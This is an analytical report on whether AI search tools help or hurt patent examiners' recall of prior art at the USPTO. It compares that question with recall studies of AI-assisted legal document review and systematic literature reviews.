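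Chikkamath and colleagues doubt that better scores on patent benchmarks always mean better searching. They examined a public USPTO competition in which the "relevant" patents were the nearest neighbours a model had picked for each patent. Competitors could get extremely high scores by exploiting this and other weaknesses in the rules. Such a reference set rewards software for matching another model's output, and it leaves out the documents that such models tend to miss.

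The newer tests avoid that mistake by using official citations and decisions, but these records are incomplete too. Examiners probably compare a claim with several documents and record only the best match, according to *Is It Novel and Why?* (2026).

Examiners' citations can't serve as a human baseline either, because examiners scored against their own citations have 100 percent recall by definition. We therefore can't tell from Wang and colleagues' results whether their agents search better or worse than examiners. A fairer baseline would score an examiner in one office against the X citations from other offices, provided the examiner hadn't seen those offices' results.

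Whether a fall in effort could cancel out a tool's benefit depends on which of these recall figures is closest to the truth. Suppose again that an examiner finds 60 percent of relevant documents unaided and accepts 95 percent of those the tool shows. If the tool's recall is 87 percent, the examiner will do better with it on average even without searching elsewhere. If it is 46 percent, the examiner must also find about 30 percent of the relevant documents the tool missed to match their unaided result. None of the three studies measured what percentage of these missed documents examiners find.

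### The missing trial

No published study appears to have compared how many of the items an AI search tool misses are found by working examiners when they use the tool and when they search without it. Choudhury and colleagues came closest, but they used only one application and no examiners. Setchi and Spasić included examiners but did not test unaided search or measure recall.

Ordinary patent work can't replace controlled tests, because each application normally goes to one examiner and nobody learns what a different one would have done. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) explored this problem by giving 100 appealed cases to 14 simulated examiners. The strictest type granted the patent or invited an amendment in 7 percent of decisions, and the most lenient in 99.5 percent. These numbers don't describe real examiners, because the researchers supplied the prior art instead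 of having the simulated examiners search for it, and told the strict ones to reject when in doubt. But the paper also cites research showing that more experienced real examiners grant more patents and cite less prior art. An office that compared examiners who chose to use a tool with those who did not could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the tool.

A proper trial would give each application to several examiners, half of whom would search with the AI tool and half without it. Each examiner would use the tool for some applications and not for others, in random order, and never see the same application twice. The unaided searches would use the office's ordinary keyword and classification systems. Everyone would get the normal amount of time.

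Each application would need at least one document already known to be decisive. Successful challenges to granted patents are one source. If the trial used only these, unaided examiners might find so few of the documents that the trial could not detect a decline when examiners used the tool. The researchers should therefore add documents that one patent office found and another missed. They would also have to restrict the database to what was public before each application's relevant date and hide the later history of the case. Recent cases would be best, because the answers are less likely to be in the training data of the tool's model.

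Before the trial, the researchers would run the tool on each application and record which decisive documents it missed. The main result would be the share of these documents that examiners found with the tool, compared with the share that other examiners found without it.

In a random subset of the aided searches, the researchers could also hide some of the documents that the tool returned. This would show how much examiners rely on the tool when it misses an ordinary document rather than an unusually difficult one. They should do this sparingly, because examiners who noticed that the tool had become unreliable would behave differently.

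If search logs recorded every query, result and opened document, the researchers could also see why an examiner missed a document. It might never have appeared in any results, which would suggest that the examiner stopped early or used only the tool's search terms. If the examiner opened it and rejected it, they may have demanded stronger evidence because the tool hadn't flagged it. The examiner might also have found a different document that defeats the claim just as well. To count such finds fairly, assessors should judge all the cited documents without knowing who found them or how.

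Giving some of the applications to examiners from a neighbouring field would test Choudhury and colleagues' main claim, that domain knowledge compensates for the tool's bias. If the claim is right, examiners using the tool should find a smaller share of the documents it misses than they would without it, but the drop should be smaller in their own field than in an unfamiliar one.

A large office has enough examiners to run such a trial. Suppose unaided examiners find half of the documents the tool misses, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 35 percent. They would need about 170 searches in each group, or 340 in total. This number assumes that every search is independent, so a statistician would have to adjust it for searches that share an examiner or an application. If the tool missed the decisive document in only a third of the applications, the trial would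 need about 1,020 searches. At eight hours each, they would take roughly 8,200 hours, or less than one hour for each of the USPTO's 8,944 examiners.

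## What happened when patent offices gave examiners AI search?

The USPTO never ran a trial of that kind. It gave its AI search tool to thousands of examiners, let them use it as they liked for several years, and then made it compulsory. Two government watchdogs have since audited the office, so the American record is unusually detailed. It shows how often examiners used the tool, but not whether they found better prior art with it.

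### From optional to compulsory

The USPTO's plans for AI search go back to a funding request from September 2019. AI search was meant to suggest additional prior art to examiners as they searched, and to lead towards a "pre-search" whose results applicants could see. *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) describes the request in an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Commerce, the USPTO's parent department. The USPTO released More Like This Document in October 2021 and Similarity Search in September 2022.

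More Like This Document works only after the examiner has begun their own search and found a useful document, whereas Similarity Search works from the application itself. The helmet examiner could run it before typing any queries, and could emphasise the sentence about deceleration to change the ranking. This matters for automation bias because an examiner who starts with Similarity Search may see its results before having any idea where else to look.

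When the USPTO announced Similarity Search, it presented the tool as an addition to its other search tools and let examiners decide whether to apply the results. On October 24, 2025, *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025) required examiners, with immediate effect, to run Similarity Search on every plant and utility application. Utility applications cover most inventions. Hanlon is an assistant commissioner at the USPTO, and the MPEP is the manual that examiners follow.

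The office's director, John Squires, said, "With AI, there's no excuse for missing prior art," as quoted in *Squires Emphasizes AI, Dubs Inherited Backlog ‘An Absolute Dumpster Fire’* (2025), an article on the patent news site IPWatchdog.

There are some good excuses, though, starting with the limits of Similarity Search. Hanlon describes its output as a list of domestic and foreign patent documents. In the treadmill case, the examiner relied partly on an advertisement, which a search of patent documents can't return. Finding advertisements, journal articles and product manuals therefore depends entirely on how hard the examiner still looks for them. *AI Use at the USPTO*, an article by the law firm OBWB, adds that the tool uses the application's text and ignores its drawings. Mechanical inventors often rely on a drawing to show how the parts fit together, so the query may lack the feature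 that would lead to the best document.

The tool also takes the application's classification symbols as an input. If a contractor classifies the helmet application under lamps, Similarity Search may favour lamps, and an examiner who browses by category will probably start there too. The two searches are then not independent checks, because the same clerical error has misdirected both. Such errors are common enough that examiners told the USPTO in a 2023 survey that its classification and routing system was "broken", according to GAO.

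Under Hanlon's memo, examiners must also put their query in the application's file, along with every document it returned, except where this would reveal confidential information. Noting that they used the tool is no longer enough. This may be the most useful part of the memo. Suppose a challenger defeats the helmet patent in 2031 with the headgear application. Anyone with access to the helmet patent's file could check whether Similarity Search had listed the headgear application. If it had, the examiner overlooked or rejected a document that the tool returned. If not, the headgear application was a tool-missed item, and the examiner didn't find it by other means either.

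The files can't show whether examiners search less hard than they used to, because the same memo required every examiner of a utility application to use the tool, which eliminated the comparison group. Hanlon did not specify when in the search to use it. One examiner can spend six hours on keywords and categories and then run Similarity Search as a check, while another can start with it and base the rest of the search on its results. Both have followed the rule, but only the first has done anything like an unaided search.

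### A list for applicants

The other goal from 2019, a search that applicants could see, became the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot (ASAP!) in October 2025. For applicants who petitioned to join, software searched for similar patent documents using the application's text and classification. The office sent each applicant up to ten of the highest-ranked documents before examination began. Applicants did not have to respond, but the USPTO suggested responses including amending the claims, asking to defer examination, or abandoning the application and seeking a refund of certain fees.

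The pilot is a sensible idea, since an inventor who learns early about a document that rules out a patent can save everyone the cost of an examination. But few applicants asked to take part. By April 16, 2026, the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). Those 76 were just over 2 percent of its target of 3,200 applications. In March the USPTO (2026) had waived the petition fee and raised the number of places, and in April it moved the deadline from April 20 to June 1.

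OBWB says the pilot has since closed and little information about its results has come out. The firm thinks the office probably closed it for lack of interest, but this is a guess based on the April figures. Those figures predate the deadline by more than six weeks, so the final numbers may be higher.

Even careful evaluators could not have learned much from 76 applications. If half of the lists had contained a document that the examiner later used in a rejection, the 95 percent confidence interval would have run from about 39 to 61 percent. Applicants who volunteer for an AI search also may not be typical. The office has a poor record of evaluating pilots, too. GAO reviewed 14 earlier ones and found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven to inform decisions about expanding them.

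One participant, an anonymous patent attorney, commented under IPWatchdog's article that three of the ten documents were tangentially relevant at best and the other seven were far off the mark. This is a single unverified complaint, and it concerns precision. The attorney could not tell from the list whether the software had missed better documents or the invention was new and nothing closer existed.

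A weak list could do harm if applicants trust it. Suppose the helmet inventor's list contains a bicycle lamp and a helmet with a plain rear light, but not the headgear application. The inventor amends claim 1 to avoid the first two. The examiner then runs Similarity Search on the amended claim, and it also misses the headgear application. (OBWB could not establish whether the pilot used Similarity Search, but both tools work from much the same information.) The headgear application still defeats the claim, but the applicant's and examiner's searches appear to confirm each other.

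### What the office counted

A USPTO official told the inspector general's auditors that the office had broadly defined success for its AI search tool as implementation, so releasing the tool was enough to meet the definition. A former director had ordered the project, and staff had to deliver it quickly. By July 2024, the office had spent about $71.5 million on the tool and could not say whether it provided the intended benefit.

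Planners drafted a target for a companion tool that uses AI to classify applications. They wrote that "less than X%" of documents should need a correction by an examiner, but nobody ever replaced the X with a number.

The office did track how much examiners used the AI features. By September 2023, they had run more than 1.3 million queries with them, according to GAO. With roughly 9,000 examiners and almost two years since the first feature's release, that comes to about six queries per examiner per month. The office receives about five new applications per examiner per month, so examiners were averaging about one AI query per application well before they had to use the features. That average may combine a few heavy users with many examiners who never opened the tool.

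Usage is a very poor measure of benefit. An examiner who runs one query, trusts the list and stops counts the same as one who runs one query, finds nothing and keeps searching for six hours. The figure has been even less informative since October 2025, when the tool became compulsory, because a compulsory tool has high usage by definition. The office still tracks it closely. In *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026), the office's chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, says her staff are "looking at adoption metrics and usage all the time". She also promises that the office will make sure its AI is sound before releasing it.

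The office may know more than it has published. In 2025 it told the inspector general that it had started collecting information on whether the search tool leads to more comprehensive searches and less rework, and it agreed to set measurable objectives. It was also exploring a direct comparison of the classification software's work with its contractors' work. A similar comparison for search, with examiners in both groups, would be close to the missing trial.

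Satisfaction surveys are the closest thing to public evidence on quality, but they are a poor substitute for it. In August 2024, the inspector general's auditors sent a questionnaire to 8,805 examiners, and 1,822 (about 21 percent) completed it. Among respondents who had used the features, 40 percent were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36 percent with Similarity Search. The auditors warn that the results can't be generalised to all examiners. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The remaining users were not necessarily dissatisfied, since some may have had no strong view.

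GAO also reports results from a better sample, the USPTO's regular survey of more than 700 randomly selected examiners. In early 2024, 46 percent of them were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior-art search tools. That figure covers all the search tools, including the ordinary keyword system, so it does not measure dissatisfaction with AI search alone. Many of the complaints that GAO heard were about software that crashed or buttons that stopped working.

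Even a perfect survey would leave the main question open, because examiners don't see what the tool missed. The STAIRS lawyers were satisfied too.

The inspector general also found that the office had no plan for managing risks specific to AI. The office relied on the approval process it uses for all its software, which deals with cybersecurity and privacy, so a search tool could pass even if it missed half of the relevant Japanese patents.

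### Quality reviews

The USPTO's reviews of its examiners' work may not reveal a drop in search quality. Supervisors review at least two pieces of each examiner's work every quarter, or about 6 percent of the office actions examiners send out. The office calculates a senior examiner's error rate by dividing the number of reviews that found a clear error by all the actions the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed.

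This formula can understate an examiner's error rate because it treats unreviewed office actions as correct. If eight reviews a year cover 6 percent of an examiner's office actions, the examiner completes about 133. A clear error in all eight would then give an error rate of 8 / 133, or 6 percent. GAO found that examiners can pass on quality even when every piece of their reviewed work contains an error. Supervisors also don't have to choose the work at random, and they can leave some of the errors they find out of the evaluation.

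A separate quality office reviews a random selection, which is much better. For fiscal year 2023, it found that 84 percent of the work complied with all four of the main legal requirements, including novelty and obviousness. But a reviewer can only discover that an examiner missed a document by finding it, which means searching again with limited time. If the reviewer also starts with Similarity Search, both searches have the tool's gaps. The compliance rate could therefore stay almost the same even if the tool missed more documents.

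USPTO examiners have a financial incentive to work quickly, because they earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. One told a GAO focus group that output was "the name of the game". The USPTO gives output and quality equal weight in its appraisals. Officials believe this holds examiners more accountable for quality, but they have not checked whether it does. An examiner who has a plausible list from the tool and another application waiting gains nothing financially by trying one more category.

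### Do examiners ignore lists they did not make?

All of this assumes that examiners pay attention to the tool's list, and there is some reason to doubt it. American applicants have to submit the relevant prior art they know of, so examiners have long received lists from someone else. *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2013) followed the examination of more than a thousand patents and found that examiners rarely used the applicant's documents in rejections, relying almost entirely on prior art they had found themselves. If examiners treat an AI list the same way, it can do little to make them complacent or to help them.

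The USPTO tested this question itself between May and July 2024, according to GAO. One group of examiners decided whether applications were patentable before reading the applicant's list. In preliminary results, about 93 percent of them did not change their first office action. The unit that ran the test had 36 examiners, all experienced, so if the percentage counts people, at most two or three changed their minds.

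The result has two possible explanations. The applicants' lists may have contained nothing better than what the examiners had already found, or the examiners may have been reluctant to reconsider a decision they had made. To distinguish between these, the researchers would have needed to put a decisive document in some of the lists and check which examiners noticed it.

An earlier phase of the same project suggests that some examiners only skim. When an applicant's list had more than 100 documents, examiners spent less than an hour reviewing it in about 29 percent of cases, or under 36 seconds per document. In about 41 percent of cases they spent three to four hours, a large part of the time available for the whole search. Examiners told GAO that applicants submit long lists knowing that nobody will have time to read them properly.

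This also makes the comparison with AI imperfect. The applicant wants the patent and may bury the best document among a hundred others, so some distrust is reasonable. Similarity Search has no stake in the outcome, it ranks its results, and the examiner can adjust the query. I expect examiners to take its list more seriously than an applicant's, so the 93 percent figure is a weak guide to how they use Similarity Search.

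Some patent lawyers believe that examiners give the AI search results too much weight. OBWB, a law firm, describes an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that combine five or more documents, and suggests that examiners may be picking these documents from the Similarity Search list. The firm calls this evidence anecdotal, gives no count, and represents applicants. If the firm is right, these rejections would be commission errors, which applicants have a strong incentive to contest.

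Examiners could also have a low opinion of the list, never cite a document from it, and still search less because of it. Similarly, Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram readers could over-rely on software they said they mistrusted. Low use of the tool's documents in rejections would therefore not rule out that the list led examiners to search less.

### Compulsory use with less time

The USPTO made the tool compulsory while trying to reduce its backlog of applications. GAO's November 2026 report, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, puts the number of applications awaiting a first decision in January 2025 at about 838,000. To reduce the backlog, the office cut examiners' training, expanded the use of AI search tools and required examiners to review more applications. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, but applicants' average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent.

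The law firm Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025) puts the backlog at 788,229 for September 2025. If the two counts cover the same applications, about 50,000 of the 82,000 reduction came before Similarity Search was compulsory. The office also increased examiners' work, reduced their training and added more AI within a short period, so the totals can't be used to credit AI with the smaller backlog or to isolate any one change's effect on speed or quality. The people GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union and former officials, feared that quality could suffer. Their concern is hard to dismiss, even though the union has an interest in lighter workloads.

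The USPTO told GAO for the 2025 audit that better tools offset the pressure on examiners' time. That is true only if the tools save time, and the examiners who complained about the earlier AI tools said those tools slowed them down.

The joint-recall formula can illustrate how reduced hours would affect different examiners. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the tool's 46 percent recall, which the best similarity model achieved in its first hundred results in the test by Wang and colleagues. Suppose examiners who read the tool's list accept 95 percent of the relevant documents on it. An examiner who also searches independently finds 60 percent of all relevant documents with normal hours and 40 percent with reduced hours, whether or not the tool also returns them. An examiner who mostly stops after reading the list finds 20 percent of what the tool missed with either schedule,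 because they weren't using the extra hours.

| What the examiner does with the compulsory list | Joint recall, normal hours | Joint recall, reduced hours |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the query and ignores the results | 60% | 40% |
| Reads the results and keeps searching | 76% | 65% |
| Reads the results and mostly stops | 55% | 55% |

Sceptical examiners who ignore the list do better than examiners who rely on it when hours are normal, but worse when hours are reduced. A sceptic who notices this has a good reason to start relying on the list, so time pressure could replace algorithm aversion with automation bias in the same person.

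The shorter hours lowered the conscientious examiner's recall by 11 points but did not affect the complacent examiner's. A manager who looks only at output would conclude that the complacent examiner had adapted best to the new quotas. If the office gives that examiner the bonus, it rewards the habit that leads examiners to find the fewest of the items the tool missed.

If the tool had 87 percent recall, the highest figure in the software tests, even the examiner who mostly stops would reach 85 percent, and the problem would instead be the sceptics. The USPTO does not appear to have published the recall of Similarity Search.

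The USPTO is losing examiners whose unaided searches could have served as a baseline for comparison. The share who leave each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025, and GAO doubts that the office can reach its backlog goal of under 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer leave. *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the office planned to replace them by hiring about 900 examiners in fiscal year 2026 and 1,100 the year after. If it succeeds, perhaps a fifth of its examiners will soon be people who have never examined a utility application there without Similarity Search, and they will have had less training than their predecessors.

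### Agents, and the missing recall figure

Robertson reported in March 2026 that new tools for prior-art search and pre-examination work would reach examiners within weeks. By September, an AI plugin had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners, according to Will, and the office was considering software to draft office actions. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reported that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year. He explained that "you can pick up the phone and have conversations", which presumably means that examiners would have more time to talk to applicants.

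That would be a benefit, since a short conversation can clear up a misunderstanding that might otherwise take two rounds of letters. The effect on omissions depends on which tasks the agents take over. An agent that finds extra documents for an examiner who is still searching raises the tool's recall and changes nothing else. One that searches, selects and drafts adds another step at which evidence can be lost before it reaches the examiner. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the strongest agent's draft office actions omitted about a third of the cited documents it had found. A summary can have a similar effect before the search begins. If it describes the helmet as a "cycling safety light", the examiner may start with the wrong search terms.

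Stephens describes the office's philosophy as "the examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant". Usage figures can't show whether this happens in practice. An examiner who makes every final decision but sees only documents the software has chosen is leading in a limited sense.

No patent office appears to have published the recall of its examiners' AI-aided searches, or the share of items missed by the tool that examiners still find. That includes the European Patent Office, which has its own automated search tool, PreSearch. The USPTO could now produce a first estimate, because the October 2025 memo requires examiners to file the tool's results. Without waiting years for court challenges, it could take the decisive documents that foreign examiners cite against the same inventions and count how many were on the Similarity Search list, how many the American examiner found by other means,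 and how many neither found.

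## What happens when lawyers and literature reviewers screen documents with AI?

Lawyers and medical researchers have screened documents with trained models for many years, and unlike patent offices, they publish recall figures. In both fields, reviewers use the software's rankings to help decide which documents to leave unread, so they usually never find a relevant document that is ranked too low.

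### How technology-assisted review works

Suppose the helmet's maker is sued over failed brake lights, and its lawyers have to find the relevant messages among 100,000 emails. In technology-assisted review, they first label some emails as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from these labels which words and combinations of words distinguish the relevant emails, as Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Humans Against the Machines*. The model then ranks the remaining emails by likely relevance, and reviewers read from the top.

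The lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack invented a version called continuous active learning, in which the model retrains as the reviewers work, so each decision affects what they see next. The reviewers stop when a stopping rule indicates that they have found enough relevant documents. At that point, an engineer's complaint that "the blinky thing died again" may still be near the bottom of the list because nobody labelled anything like it.

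Nobody reads the documents below the cut-off, except for a sample used for checking. In the joint-recall formula, *u* is therefore close to zero by design, and joint recall is the share of relevant documents above the cut-off multiplied by the share of those documents that reviewers accept. Unlike an examiner, a litigation team that works this way can't make up for a weak tool with a keyword search.

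### The 2011 comparison with manual review

In 2011, Grossman and Cormack challenged many lawyers' assumption that the safest method was to have a person read every document. They used data from a 2009 TREC exercise in which eleven teams used software to search more than 800,000 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. Grossman and Cormack took five results from the two best teams, one of which was Cormack's own, and compared them with the judgments of people who had read samples of the collection for TREC.

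| Subject of the request | Manual readers | Manual recall | Recall with software | Manual precision | Precision with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
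| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The difference in average precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not.

Keeling and colleagues, who use such software in almost all their cases, consider Grossman and Cormack's comparison unfair. People on the software teams had read the results and removed false leads, so the study compared people with software to people without it. Law firms face that choice, but the comparison provides little evidence of how the model performs alone.

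Choosing the two best teams also affects the comparison with manual review. All 24 results that teams submitted to TREC had an average recall of 41 percent, compared with 59 percent for the manual readers. This matters to anyone buying an average product, although the 24 results covered two extra requests and included one team's deliberately low-effort attempts.

The complaint that law students did some of the manual reading is weaker, because the students' recall was 76 and 80 percent, while the professionals missed most of the relevant documents on two of their three requests. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professionals had wrongly rejected and judged 65 percent of them plainly relevant, including an email whose author expected to be shredding until 11 a.m.

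TREC's appeals process may have helped the software teams. They could contest any judgment that went against them, and a senior lawyer then ruled on it without hearing from the original readers. Relevant documents that both sides missed were never appealed, so both recall figures are probably too high. The software is now obsolete, and the data are stronger evidence against manual review than for any particular product.

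### Language models take the first pass

Technology-assisted review was a common way to find relevant documents by April 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026). Many lawyers still hesitated to use it for privilege review, the search for confidential legal communications that a party may withhold.

Language models can screen documents using written instructions instead of labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, describes prompting the model with the same kind of protocol that human reviewers receive.

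To validate recall, a party can ask an expert to judge a random sample of the whole collection, including the documents that reviewers rejected. In the Redgrave test on opioid documents, the expert found 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000. The review team, working with active-learning software, had kept 47 of them, a recall of 64 percent (95 percent interval, 52 to 75 percent). A generative AI tool had flagged 64 of the 73, or 87.7 percent (interval, 78 to 94 percent).

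Robert Keeling, the lead author of the 2020 defence of human reviewers, also led this study. In *Results Are In*, published on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools, Keeling explains that the documents were chosen to be difficult. Grossman and Cormack, who had argued for software over manual review, then disputed the finding that the AI performed better.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the 64 percent figure counts only documents that the software ranked highly enough to be read and that reviewers then accepted, whereas the 88 percent figure counts everything the AI flagged, with no reviewer to reject any of it. Their reanalysis calculates both measures for each tool.

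| Software | Recall if the software decides | Recall if the reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 97.2% | 64.4% |
| Generative AI | 87.7% | 59.5% |

Recall was low because the reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no ranking could have brought it much above 66 percent. The 97.2 percent is less impressive because it covers all 34,409 documents that the software sent to the reviewers. That is about three quarters of the collection, which would be impractical to hand over.

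The AI reached 88 percent only when documents it had labelled "marginal" or "error" were counted as relevant. The expert judged only 28.6 percent of the flagged documents relevant. For the whole collection, that would mean handing over about 10,000 documents, about seven in ten of them irrelevant.

Cormack and Grossman invented a rival method, which they report performed about as well as the AI and runs quickly and cheaply on ordinary computers. They distinguished the software's misses from the reviewers' without relying on that claim.

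In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues report that the same AI tool achieved 89 percent recall and 85 percent precision on 1,600 documents from a real case, measured against human reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers had rejected relevant documents as often as the Redgrave team did, the AI's measured precision would have fallen each time it correctly marked one of those documents as relevant, while repeating the reviewers' mistake would not have lowered its scores.

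### Screening and stopping in systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to collect every study on a question, such as how well a blood test detects an infection. The reviewers search databases with a long keyword query, screen the titles and abstracts, which can number in the thousands, and then read the papers that pass in full. Software can rank the abstracts as it ranks emails, but here too the reviewers must decide when to stop screening.

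Many stopping rules aim for a target recall, commonly 70 percent in technology-assisted review. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, argue that this can be the wrong goal, because a few large studies may settle a question while dozens of small ones add little. They propose stopping once the evidence is sufficient for a decision. Under one of their rules, Confidence Boundary, reviewers stop when the 95 percent interval for a test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold.

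They simulated several rules on 135 questions from published reviews of diagnostic tests. Each question was whether a test detects at least 75 percent of people with a disease.

| Reviewers stop when | Average recall | Documents left unread | Same answer as with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New relevant studies become much rarer ("knee" rule) | 90.9% | 74.7% | 98.1% |
| Five relevant studies from a random sample have all come up | 99.9% | 33.2% | 99.7% |
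| An estimate of the total suggests they have reached 70% recall | 98.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| The interval clears the threshold (Confidence Boundary) | 41.5% | 74.1% | 92.6% |

Confidence Boundary usually gave the right answer with well under half of the studies. Stopping at 70 percent recall gave the right answer less often, 88.9 percent of the time. Recall is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a search supports the right decision. A real team also can't stop at exactly 70 percent recall, because it doesn't know how many relevant studies exist.

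But Confidence Boundary still reversed the answer to about ten of the 135 questions. The knee rule reversed fewer while leaving about as much unread. Stopping early is also riskier if the ranking favours one kind of study, because the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

### What language models leave out

Systematic reviewers who use a language model to screen abstracts usually want very high recall. *SESR-Eval* (2025), which introduces a dataset for testing such models, sets a goal of at least 95 percent recall with about 50 percent precision. The models rated papers on a scale, and raising the rating required for inclusion increased precision from 12 to 50 percent but reduced recall from 100 to 23 percent. At 50 percent precision, a team would have missed about three quarters of the relevant papers. Newer models may do much better, but teams still have to choose a threshold,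 and a small change in it can exclude many studies.

Models can also miss studies before screening starts. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports that model-written database queries had about 15 percent lower recall on average than manual ones. An earlier study had found gaps of 35 and 60 percent on the same two collections, so the models were improving quickly.

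Average recall doesn't show which studies are missed. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues had researchers and a language model each select papers from a set of 280 on changes in food systems. The two selections overlapped by only 20 percent, and the researchers chose more work from outside the dominant Western research community. Without being asked for either approach, the model wrote a review that was critical and attentive to power from the researchers' selection, and a mainstream, politically neutral one from its own.

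The low overlap doesn't prove that the model chose badly, because the researchers had preferences too. But a reader given only the model's review wouldn't have known that another reading of the field was possible. Lahlou and colleagues call this the "bias of ignorance", meaning that users don't know what they didn't get.

### The test against 102 articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured how many relevant articles AI tools missed in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*. Schultz had earlier led a review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe, and had collected 102 articles that used the phrase. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five AI tools to find as many of these articles as possible.

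The coding agent Codex did best, with 42 of the 102 articles, just ahead of ChatGPT Deep Research with 40. The other three tools found far fewer: 16 for Gemini Deep Research, 15 for Claude Code and 7 for the web version of Claude. Together the five tools found 57 and missed 45, although some of the 45 may be among 19 articles that Gemini counted but didn't list.

Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, so missing one of those might not matter. But individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss it in substance. The tools also found a smaller share of the older articles, 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019 compared with 78 percent of those published since 2020.

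Lack of access explained much of the shortfall. After a researcher logged in to the university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code 79. The American Meteorological Society's website had also refused Claude Code's automated requests, even for free articles. Logging in got the tools past some blocks on automated requests, so the test can't separate the effect of subscriptions from that of avoiding blocks. One British journal offers its older articles only as scanned images, which a text search can't match.

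A user could not have seen any of this from the lists. Four of the five tools reported only articles in the benchmark, so their precision was perfect, but their recall ranged from 7 to 41 percent. The STAIRS lawyers were in much the same position, because their results were mostly relevant and did not show what was missing. A second tool would have added some articles, but it could not reliably reveal what was still missing, because the same paywalls and scanned pages block several tools at once.

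The test covered one topic and ran each tool once, so the differences between products may be due to chance. The researchers also gave three tools all 102 articles to classify. Each tool correctly identified all 18 substantial articles, but also classed between 40 and 79 percent of the passing mentions as substantial.

### Who checks the excluded documents?

*SESR-Eval* assumes that a researcher checks only the papers the model includes. The researcher can remove irrelevant papers but can't recover relevant ones the model excluded, so human review can raise precision but can only lower recall or leave it unchanged.

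The size of the loss varies greatly. In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling and colleagues reported that lawyers who reviewed a model's selections raised precision from 81 to 96 percent and lost less than 3 points of recall. In a rebuttal, *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) recalculated the results and estimated that precision rose only to 89 percent and recall fell from 75 to 72 percent. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2024) deny making an error in a rejoinder with the same title as the 2020 article.

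According to Grossman and Cormack's figures, the reviewers accepted 1,236 of the 1,293 relevant documents the model had selected, so *a* was about 96 percent, compared with about 66 percent in the Redgrave test. The 95 percent in the earlier patent examples is therefore plausible but far from guaranteed.

Some of the Redgrave reviewers' "misses" may have been reasonable disagreements. The expert rejected 61 percent of the documents that the reviewers accepted, which suggests that the expert and the reviewers had different ideas of relevance. Such disagreement is common. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports low agreement when new assessors judged the documents in an existing search test, though the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. Changing the assessor can therefore change a tool's measured recall without changing which tool ranks higher.

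In continuous active learning, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a relevant email also trains the model to rank similar emails lower. The mistake makes relevant emails look rarer than they are, so a rule that stops the review when few new ones are being found may end it sooner. Fletcher and Stevenson's simulations took the relevance labels as given and did not test these effects.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers agree with a model more often when they can see its classification. The Redgrave reviewers rejected many relevant documents that the software had sent them, so they don't seem to have deferred to it. But in the 2020 experiment, by Grossman and Cormack's estimate, reviewers accepted 148 of the 309 irrelevant documents that the model had selected. That could be automation bias, or those documents may have been hard to judge.

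Counting how often reviewers agree with a model also can't show whether the model influenced them. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) cites research by Webber, Chandar and Carterette, which found that the chance of two assessors disagreeing depended strongly on a document's rank. Reviewers might therefore agree with a model more at some ranks than at others even if it didn't influence them. To test for influence, researchers would have to give the same documents to two groups of reviewers and show the model's verdict to only one group.

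### Unaided review was never complete

The best argument for these tools is how much people miss without them. The STAIRS lawyers found about a fifth of the relevant documents, and professional reviewers at TREC found 25 and 37 percent on two requests. Keeling and colleagues describe another study in which two teams of people re-reviewed documents from a real case and selected only 49 and 54 percent of the documents the original reviewers had selected. Two software systems selected about as many of them, 46 and 53 percent.

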